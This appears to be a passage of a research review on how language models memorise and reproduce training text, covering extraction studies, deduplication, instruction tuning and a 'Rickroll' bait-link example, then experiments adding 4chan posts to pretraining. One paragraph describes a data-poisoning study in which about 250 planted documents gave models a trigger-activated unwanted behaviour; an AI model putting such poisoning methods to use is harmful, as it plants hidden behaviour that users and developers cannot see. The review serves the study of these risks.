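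| Copies on the page | 1.5 billion parameters | 334 million | 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | Yes | Yes | Only with the ID |
| 113 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 76 | Yes | Only with the ID | No |
| 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 51 (two links) | Yes | Only with the ID | No |
| 35 | Yes | Only with the ID | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 (two links) | No | No | No |
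| 8 | No | No | No |

The 33-copy threshold is approximate. None of these Reddit links had between 18 and 32 copies, so the largest model might have reproduced one with fewer than 33. The medium model missed a link with 72 copies but reproduced one with 56, so something other than the count mattered too. GPT-2 also did not always need 33 copies to reproduce text. In another part of the study, Carlini and colleagues got the largest model to write an 87-character random string that occurred only 10 times in the training data, all in one document.

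OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on the whole collection about 12 times. A link with 33 copies on the page therefore appeared roughly 400 times during training, and one with 17 copies appeared about 200 times.

The test was generous because one success in 10,000 tries was enough, and its prompt was a piece of formatting code that no customer would type. The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", but 799 correct digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

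### Model size, copies and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with about 500,000 passages. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count the copies of each passage. For each passage length, they sampled 1,000 passages from each narrow range of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. The model always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding).

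The share of passages that the models completed followed the same kind of curve for model size, number of copies and prompt length:

share ≈ a + b × log₁₀(x)

Here x is one of the three quantities, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying x by ten adds b percentage points, however large x already is. For model size, b was 19, so doubling the number of parameters added about 6 points. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages with prompts of 50 tokens and 65% with prompts of 450 tokens.

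The share of passages the models completed rose steadily as the number of copies in the training data increased from 2 to about 900, with no threshold. In rare cases, the models completed passages that had only a few copies. The 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of passages that had 100 copies when it was given 150 tokens of context.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many heavily repeated passages. When they sampled the Pile at random and used passages of 1,000 tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model completed only 7%. Some passages are also easy to guess. GPT-2, which wasn't trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the main test set, but a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memory.

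The link between repetition and memorisation was less consistent in T5, a family of models that learn by filling in missing words. T5 memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group consisted mostly of blank space. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorised only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, though the test was different because T5 doesn't continue text from left to right.

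### Adding the copies deliberately

Text that appears many times in natural data often differs from other text in other ways too. A software licence appears on thousands of pages and is also written in predictable language, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or predictability made a model memorise it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding the text themselves. They took partly trained versions of Pythia, another family of open models, and continued the training twice from the same point. The two runs used the same data, except that one included new passages at a controlled frequency.

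One exposure had little effect. Shortly after training once on a passage in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens of it. A batch is the group of examples used for each update to the weights. The number of tokens fell as batches got larger, and Pythia's actual pretraining used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues concluded that models below 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

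They also looked at rare passages that the same model seemed to have memorised anyway. Of these, 54% were templates, where the prompt already supplied the parts that vary. Another 21% had near-copies elsewhere in the data, which an exact search doesn't count because their spacing, punctuation or wording differs. Most of the others followed a simple pattern, such as a sequence of numbers.

Huang and colleagues also tried passages with their tokens shuffled into random order. The models usually memorised less of these than of normal text, which suggests that the random characters of a video code are hard to learn. But the code is only 11 characters long. Models could reproduce about five tokens of a shuffled passage after one exposure, and the code may not be much longer than that. Results for passages of 50 or 100 tokens may therefore overstate how many copies of a link a model needs to see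 to memorise it.

### Passages that disappear and come back

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, disagree about single exposures. They chose complex passages that appeared once early in training, and tested later snapshots of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They gave each snapshot 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real text. The models never memorised the vast majority of these passages. For some, though, the count fell from more than 50 edits to fewer than 10 within 10,000 training steps, although the model hadn't trained on the passage again. Duan and colleagues call this "latent memorization".

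They could also recover latent passages without further training. They made 200 copies of the model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and kept the best answer. This worked about as well as the later snapshot, but not for passages that the model hadn't memorised or hadn't yet trained on. Asking the original model 200 times at each of four temperatures didn't recover the latent passages.

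Near-copies could explain part of this result. Duan and colleagues excluded any passage that shared a run of 30 tokens or more with another training example, but a slightly reworded copy would get past that filter. Two of the examples they print are an automated message from an Ubuntu help channel and a website disclaimer, and both kinds of text usually exist in many versions. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-copies should count as exposures because the model has trained on their content. The evidence that a passage can disappear from a model's output and later return is stronger than the evidence that one exposure was enough for the model to memorize it.

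*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* also points out that failing to extract a string isn't evidence that it was absent from the training data. If Duan and colleagues are right, a bait link that never appears when a company tests one version of a model could appear in the next version, even if the company has added no new copies.

### How many tries

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer, but an assistant that picks tokens partly at random may write a memorised string in only some of its answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed counting a string as extractable if it appears at least once in n tries with probability p or more. If the chance of success on each try is q, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The definition therefore requires

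1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

A tester can calculate q from one run, without generating thousands of answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token.

In one of their examples, greedy decoding failed because the correct token was only the second most likely at one point, and the text diverged from the passage after that. With random sampling, Pythia 12B produced the complete passage 16.2% of the time. By the formula, the chance of seeing it at least once is slightly above 50% after four tries and above 90% after 14.

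In a test of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Luck alone doesn't explain the increase, because even very large numbers of tries produced under 1% of emails that weren't in the training data.

For an individual user, greedy results can instead exaggerate the risk. If the tester requires 99.9% certainty of seeing a passage, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 169 tries per email to match the greedy rate. A business faces more risk because it has many users. In the invented example from the Rickroll section, the assistant sent the Rickroll link in one of every thousand answers that promised a video. One customer would probably never see it, but the company would have a 50% chance of having sent it to someone after 693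 such answers and a 90% chance after 2,302.

By the same formula, the researchers' 10,000 GPT-2 continuations gave them a 90% chance of finding any link that the model wrote at least 0.023% of the time.

### The same copies in more data

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of other training data, which studies of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo couldn't do because each family was trained on one fixed collection. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Some models trained only on ordinary web text. The others trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions, which the researchers randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. These additions made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one.

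In nearly all the tests, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the smaller ones and needed fewer copies to do so.

For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues report a score for how well an observer could tell text they had added to the training data from similar text they had left out. The observer uses only how well the model predicted each text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means no mistakes.

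| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 1B model needed about four times as many copies of a book passage as the 8B model to reach a score of 0.73. These scores measure whether training on a passage had a detectable effect on the model, and a model needs more copies to reproduce the text. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably changed the predictions of the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, but it only began to reproduce the passage exactly at 16 copies.

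The timing of the copies also affected memorisation. When the researchers added the copies only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model hadn't memorised them. Snapshots showed memorisation rising while the copies were being added and fading afterwards, even for text with 256 copies. Copies confined to the last quarter had a stronger effect than copies spread over the whole run.

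That fading can be consistent with the persistent memories that Duan and colleagues found, because *Hubble* reports averages over all the added text, while they concentrated on the few passages that survived. Neither result gives much reason to expect a model to forget the Rickroll. The link is on so many pages that, in shuffled training data, it would keep coming up until the end of training.

### From 1 to 128 exposures

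*Hubble*'s six levels of repetition leave wide gaps, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies either rely on copies already in the data or try only a few levels. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) used 12 levels. They divided excerpts from Project Gutenberg books into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced so that no group was easier to predict than the others. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, in which each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times, depending on its group.

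One model was trained on text in its normal order. The other was also trained to fill in missing middles, which is useful for completing computer code. For that model, the training program split each copy of an excerpt at new points into a beginning, a middle and an end, then put the middle last. Both models were trained on each excerpt the same number of times, but the excerpt was arranged differently each time for the second.

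The test gave each model 100 tokens and calculated its chance of writing the next 32 exactly. A chance of at least 0.1% counted as extraction. The left-to-right model met that threshold on 3,279 excerpt windows, about 1% of those tested, and the other model met it on 2,230, about 0.7%.

For the left-to-right model, extraction rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, as it had for GPT-Neo, so each doubling added about the same amount. For the fill-in-the-middle model, it rose roughly linearly. That model was well behind at low exposure counts but slightly ahead at 128. With longer targets, it needed more exposures to catch up.

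Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that identical copies concentrate a model's probability on one long continuation, and that varied copies spread it over many partial ones. They warn against extending either curve beyond 128. The straight line can't continue forever, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

### Count or proportion

*Hubble* suggests that a text's share of the training data matters more for memorisation than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues make the strong claim that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk. Their experiment clearly shows that models memorise a text less when the number of copies stays the same and the corpus grows. It doesn't establish that five times the data needs exactly five times the copies to produce the same memorisation.

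Also in October 2025, Souly and colleagues got a different result for another kind of learning. They trained models to produce an unwanted behaviour in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size they tested, even though the larger models trained on much more ordinary text. If only the planted documents' share of the training data mattered, the larger models should have needed many more.

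Triggers and memorised passages might follow different rules for at least two reasons. One is that a trigger can be a phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so additional web pages don't teach the model a competing response to it. A passage from a book, however, consists mostly of common phrases, and more data means more pages where different words follow those phrases.

The other reason is that a model reciting a passage has to get every token right, whereas many different outputs can count as the same unwanted behaviour. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 95%, it completes 50 tokens about 8% of the time. At 93%, it does so less than 3% of the time. Extra data that slightly weakens what the model learned could therefore stop it from reciting a passage without making much difference to a trigger. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, because the two studies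 used different models, planted text and measures of success.

A bait link probably combines both situations, since the Rickroll's code competes with other video codes mainly for the first few characters. If the rest of the web doubles in size and the number of Rickrolls stays the same, the model should become less likely to start that code. After "dQw", the model's ability to finish the code depends on whether the code appeared often enough in training, and extra pages with other links should do little harm. Someone could test this by measuring the probability of each part of the code in models trained on different amounts of data.

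### Why deduplication misses the Rickroll

Deduplication usually removes whole documents that are identical or nearly identical. This removes copies of a news story that appears on fifty websites, but it doesn't remove the Rickroll link from a forum post, a software manual and a music article that have nothing else in common. It also misses repeats within a page. OpenAI had deduplicated GPT-2's data by document, and one page still had 359 copies of the same Reddit link.

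Some developers also delete repeated passages. The 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues tested models trained on a web collection from which other researchers had removed repeated 50-token strings. Among passages that originally had fewer than 35 copies, the model memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% without deduplication. Deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that methods fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes inevitably miss some copies, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

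The Rickroll address has 43 characters, so it can't fill 50 tokens. A 50-token rule would catch it only where the surrounding words were also repeated. A much shorter limit would also delete ordinary phrases and the start of every YouTube link. A developer could search for the video's code and replace it with a placeholder, leaving the discussion of the prank in place, but this only works for pranks the developer already knows about.

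### The same code in different surroundings

The pages that remain after deduplication may be especially good at teaching the link because each one puts the same code in a new context. *Hubble* reports a close parallel with biographies of invented people, each of which included a random 32-character identifier. Models trained on identical copies could write the identifier when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point, but not when it contained only the person's name.

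In another experiment, Wei and colleagues had a different AI model reword every copy of a biography while keeping the facts the same. After the larger model trained on many reworded copies, the name alone was a better prompt for recovering personal details than after training on identical copies. A prompt with everything except the missing detail worked less well, and accuracy in picking that detail from a list fell from 100% to 89%. The small model couldn't write out the details at all after training on reworded copies.

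GPT-2 learned its Reddit links in one fixed context, and the researchers had to recreate that context to extract them. The Rickroll link appears under many false labels, which makes it more like the reworded biographies and could explain why a simple request for a tutorial can bring it up. Varied contexts don't always help memorisation. The fill-in-the-middle model was also trained on excerpts in changing arrangements, and it memorised fewer of them exactly when they were repeated only a few times. This may be because those excerpts were long, whereas a video code is short and always stays in one piece.

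Partial overlap between pages seems to matter too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages a model had memorised during fine-tuning with passages it had learned in a similar way but hadn't memorised. The memorised passages shared many more eight-token fragments with the rest of the fine-tuning data. If the same holds in pretraining, counting only identical pages would underestimate how often a model is trained on a bait link.

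### Why 33 doesn't carry over

By a rough calculation, GPT-2's threshold of 33 copies could be much higher for other models. GPT-2 read its data 12 times, so if the number of exposures matters, the equivalent for a model that reads its data once is about 400 copies. If the share of the data matters, the number is much higher. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes come to about 10 billion tokens, at four characters per token. Dolma, the public collection behind the first OLMo models, has three trillion tokens, or 300 times as many, so the equivalent there is roughly 10,000 copies.

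Neither figure is a prediction for current models. Most are much larger than GPT-2, so they should need fewer repeats to memorise a link. A link scattered across thousands of pages is also a different case from one repeated on a single page. GPT-2 may have learned relatively little from each repeat, because it could sometimes copy the link from a few lines earlier instead of recalling it. All these experiments tested base models or similar ones, and instruction tuning can change how readily a model outputs what it has memorised.

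The Rickroll probably passes either threshold, since its code appears more than 91,000 times on GitHub alone. A minor prank with a few hundred copies might pass one threshold but not the other.

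## Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Most of the repetition experiments tested base models, but the assistants people use are also instruction-tuned. Tuning might erase a memorised string from the weights, or it might only make the string appear less often in answers. The difference matters to a company like Lindy, because a later change to the model could bring back a string that is still in the weights.

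Meta released both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, so researchers can compare the model before and after instruction tuning. The most direct comparison tested recall of copyrighted books rather than pranks, and researchers disagree about how to count recalled text.

### Coverage of the same books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested both versions on the same books. The model gets 100 tries at writing each passage of a few hundred words from a summary. A program searches every answer for runs of at least five consecutive words that also appear in the book, leaving out phrases that the summary supplied. The score, "book memorization coverage", is the percentage of the book's words that fall inside at least one of these runs. If one answer in 100 shares six consecutive words with the book,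 those six words count as covered, even if the rest of the answer is different.

The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. The instruction-tuned version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Further fine-tuning on text that didn't include these books raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Even a model that has memorised nothing gets some coverage by chance. Liu and colleagues estimated this chance level by comparing books with answers that models wrote about unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The tuned Llama's lowest score is therefore about what chance would produce, while its highest is roughly three standard deviations above the average. The estimate came from other models, so it is only a rough guide to Llama.

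A low score doesn't show that the tuned model couldn't recite the book, either. The study's standard prompt asks for a passage in the author's style, and a good assistant responds by writing a new one. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this before any further fine-tuning. Its coverage averaged 7.4% over 81 books, and it never matched more than 26 words in a row. Some of the drop in Llama's score may likewise come from following the request better, whether or not it lost the memorised text.

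### Five words or thirty-seven

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the coverage score isn't a valid measure of memorisation. Cooper co-wrote several studies of how to measure it, including *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. He agrees that some language models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. In other work, he and his colleagues extracted a nearly exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model in the same family. He also accepts that the longest matches Liu and colleagues found, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine.

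He objects to the percentages. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that has never seen the book has a 50% chance of guessing each next word and gets 100 tries. It will get a particular five-word run right about 3% of the time, so it has a 96% chance of getting it right at least once. For a 37-word run, that chance is less than one in a billion.

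The summaries make short matches even easier. They name the characters and describe events in their original order, so a capable model can piece together a phrase it hasn't memorized. Cooper's example is a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" could get credit for eight words of an imaginary book. The program wouldn't remove the phrase, because the summary never contains five words of it in a row.

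Cooper found that 24 of 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20% and 51% even though no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in one control, even though Liu and colleagues said that control produced virtually no long copied passages. Cooper wanted them to run the whole test on books published after the models were trained, where any coverage would have to be a false positive.

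In the November 2026 version of the study, Liu and colleagues answer part of this criticism by reporting the lengths of the matches. In the larger of their two main sets of tests on fine-tuned models, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered words, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the long runs covered about 3% of a typical book. They covered much more of a few popular books. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

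The 11.1% estimate of chance coverage helps too, but it can't detect leaks from the summaries, because it compares each answer with a book its summary didn't describe. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the length of the longest match. This finding supports the long matches, which Cooper already accepts, more than the short ones.

Cooper doesn't discuss the Llama comparison, but his doubts also apply to its percentages. Short matches and phrases borrowed from the summary probably don't explain the whole gap between 92.0% and 24.5%, since they could raise the tuned version's score too. If anything, an assistant that follows a summary closely should borrow more from it. A comparison that counted only runs of 50 words or more would be easier to interpret.

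Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment, their word for this kind of tuning, "hides memorization rather than removing it". This is a fair description for long passages. A model can't write hundreds of consecutive words of a book by luck, so if it does so after further training on other text, the tuned weights must already have contained the passage. The description is too strong for the short matches, because nobody knows how many of them the model had memorised.

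The word can also wrongly suggest that a string can't appear unless someone modifies the model. The string may only have become rarer, and a company that sends enough answers could still send it to somebody.

### Undesirable words in the output layer

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for traces of pretraining in the model's weights, without generating any text. At the last step, a model turns its internal state, a list of numbers h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this with a matrix W that has one row per token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with h, so the score is higher when the two line up better.

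Miyashita broke this matrix down with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in which h can point, and S gives the strength of each. The matching column of U shows how much each token gains when h points that way. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens that gain most. The tokens in each list tend to become more likely together.

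Of the three models Miyashita examined, only Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, had groups containing words that Miyashita considered ethically inappropriate to print. Gemma 2 2B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is available only in a tuned version, had none. Both the base and the tuned version of Qwen had several of these groups, which suggests that the words came from pretraining and that tuning didn't remove them. Since Miyashita withheld the words, readers can't tell whether they are slurs, pornography or something else, though anyone can download Qwen and repeat the analysis.

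A group of words can survive tuning without appearing in the model's normal answers. Gemma's most coherent group consists of English spellings from before the nineteenth century, when printers used a "long s" that looks like an f. The group is almost identical before and after tuning, but Gemma doesn't normally use these spellings when it answers people. The matrix determines which words a given internal state makes more likely, while the rest of the network determines which state the model is in. Tuning can change how the network reaches those states without changing the matrix. Miyashita attributes Gemma's ability to follow instructions to changes in the rest of the network.

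A model's vocabulary can include web junk that the model barely uses. GPT-OSS-120B has single tokens for Chinese lottery-spam phrases, and Miyashita found that they are among the tokens most weakly connected to the strong directions. But a model may need a strong representation of an offensive word to recognise an insult or explain why a post is cruel.

The comparison between versions also has a technical weakness. Each direction has two opposite ends, and the published code lists only the tokens at the end that the decomposition arbitrarily treats as positive. Miyashita reports that tuning replaced some groups of brackets in Qwen with words from several languages, but part of that change could come from the code listing the other end. This doesn't cast doubt on the groups that appear in both versions, but finding out whether Qwen uses those words would require reading its answers, as researchers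 have done with models trained on 4chan posts.

### The same 25 jokes

The closest experiment on humour is in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023), which repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke. More than 90% of the 1,008 jokes collected were versions of the same 25, such as the one about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field. Familiar jokes had survived instruction tuning. But the researchers had asked for jokes, so the result is weak evidence about pranks that nobody requested, and it is too old to give a rate for the models of 2026.

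Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to the model underlying ChatGPT, so their experiment also couldn't show whether tuning had narrowed ChatGPT's range of jokes or pretraining had set it. Pretraining must have played a large part, because the scarecrow joke is all over the web and a base model that predicts web text well should tell it often.

Tuning can then exaggerate the preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, and that training on their choices pushes a model towards its most typical answers, much as lowering the temperature does. If a base model tells one joke ten times as often as another, and the raters' preference is strong enough to square the probabilities, the tuned model will tell the first joke 100 times as often as the other.

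Their remedy was to prompt models for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, which included jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. A new prompt couldn't have done that if tuning had erased the alternatives, so tuning seems to have made the less common jokes rarer without removing them.

A more direct test would be to ask the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for a thousand jokes each, at the same temperature, and count the distinct ones. If the base model also kept repeating a couple of dozen jokes, tuning would explain less of the repetition.

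### From books to bait links

The main lesson that carries over from books is that a tuned model may still have a bait link in its weights even if the link doesn't appear in its answers. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own support emails should therefore test for bait links again afterwards, even if the original model never produced one.

Memorised text can also appear in response to a request that is only loosely related to it. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o, 39.9% of the verbatim runs longer than 20 words came from a different passage than the one summarised, though the two tended to be on similar subjects. A Rickroll in response to a request for a tutorial is comparable, since the user hasn't mentioned Rick Astley.

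Models from different companies also recall the same books. Coverage scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher between GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Six models from five companies had all memorized the Rickroll's video code in November 2024. Shared web data is the obvious explanation in both cases, although the models also worked from the same summaries, which could account for some of their agreement on books.

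Book passages are a poor guide to links because they are much longer. Cooper's minimum of 37 words guards against lucky guesses, but a video code is far shorter and still practically impossible to guess. Tuning is also less likely to disrupt recall of a short string. Suppose a base model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, and tuning reduces that to 90%. The chance of completing a 400-token passage falls from about 2% to almost nothing, while the chance of completing an eight-token code falls from 92% to 43%. The same tuning could stop a model from reciting novels but leave it able to produce a Rickroll link.

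Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages that models had reproduced. About 13% of the passages over 150 words were missing from both, even when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the models trained on complete pirated books. The Rickroll's code also differs from these passages in how it is repeated, since it is scattered across many thousands of unrelated web pages.

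The most important difference is probably that companies try to stop models from copying books. They face lawsuits over it and have cited their training methods and output filters in their defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer, with "RECITATION" as the reason, when it began to reproduce a book. A YouTube address doesn't create the same legal problem, and a person comparing two answers may never click the links. Tuning may therefore have reduced the recall of novels without much effect on bait links. Llama 3.1 8B, which readily gave the blogger a Rickroll, belongs to the same family as the 405B model.

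Llama 3.1 would be suitable for comparing how likely the base and tuned versions of one model are to produce a bait link, a comparison nobody seems to have published. A tester could give both versions the same unfinished answer, ending partway through a YouTube address, and calculate the probability that each completes the Rickroll's code. That would measure whether tuning had weakened memorization of the code. The tester would also need to count how often each version starts a YouTube address when it has no real video to link to, because a model that stopped inventing links would produce fewer Rickrolls even if it still had the code memorized.

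## Models trained on 4chan posts and viral tweets

The test proposed for the Rickroll's code wouldn't detect a mocking or hostile manner, which has no fixed string to look for. Researchers have instead trained models on known amounts of rude or shallow text and measured how they behave afterwards. Two of these experiments seem to disagree. In one, adding 4chan posts to pretraining made it easier to reduce the models' toxicity later. In the other, training on a small amount of popular tweets did damage that more tuning couldn't fully repair.

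An earlier and less careful attempt came in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, named it GPT-4chan and let it post there.

### 4chan posts from the start of training

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. They increased the share of /pol/ posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each mixture twice, with different random seeds. The amount of C4 stayed the same while the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm.

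Li and colleagues exaggerate when they describe 4chan as almost completely toxic. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues ran a million posts from the same /pol/ dataset through Google's Perspective API, which rates how offensive a text is from 0 to 1. The average was 0.346, compared with 0.214 to 0.262 for four Reddit forums, and only about 28% of the posts reached 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic". So the 4chan share of the training data also contained plenty of ordinary argument.

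Adding 4chan posts to the training data had little effect on the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan posts, 32.8% when they made up 20% of the data and 31.4% when they made up 25%. The models also got better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose.

### The entanglement hypothesis

The experiment started from an idea about how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

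Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1. The score is 0 if concept i is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it shares a line with one of them.

When two concepts are entangled, suppressing one also affects the other. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the medical direction, and the model may start to write nonsense about medicine. If the overlap is 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units.

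Li and colleagues suspected that a concept that is rare in the training data has to share its direction with more common ones, and that more examples would give it its own direction. They first tested this on tiny models with four internal dimensions, trained on data from three simple random processes with 12 features in total. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

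For OLMo, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. They compared the model trained on no 4chan data with the one trained on 25%. Probes on the 4chan model were more accurate on average, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points. The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and steering relies on the best heads.

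The probes show that the 4chan model separated toxic from harmless text somewhat better. They don't measure entanglement, which the researchers calculated only in the tiny models.

### Toxicity before and after treatment

To steer a model, the researchers picked 30 attention heads whose probes were accurate. As the model generated text, they shifted the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction, at one of three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

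They then had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Toxigen's prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tended to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. The toxicity scores below come from the Perspective API, rescaled to 0–100. The loss is the average −log p penalty on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

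| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
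| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected, since more of the text in its training data continued with an insult. But after each treatment, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. According to the entanglement account, the 4chan model had a clearer internal distinction between toxic and harmless text, so each treatment could target toxicity more precisely.

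The size of the benefit depends heavily on the treatment. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model scored less than two points lower on Toxigen, a small difference for an experiment with two seeds. The DPO result is more impressive because DPO cut toxicity far more in the 4chan model on both tests, at almost the same loss, and companies commonly use this kind of training on real assistants.

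Strong steering produced the lowest scores, but it made both models worse at predicting text. The 4chan model's loss rose by 0.61, from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 7% to about 4%. The clean model's loss rose by 0.28. Lower entanglement should have made the increase smaller for the 4chan model than for the clean one, unless the same setting pushed the 4chan model harder.

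Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering gives the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, and strong steering gives the clean model a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). Steering may help so much more on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on statements from it. The evidence from steering is therefore less convincing than the headline figure of 2.63 suggests, and I would put more weight on the DPO results.

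### Why the benefit turns around

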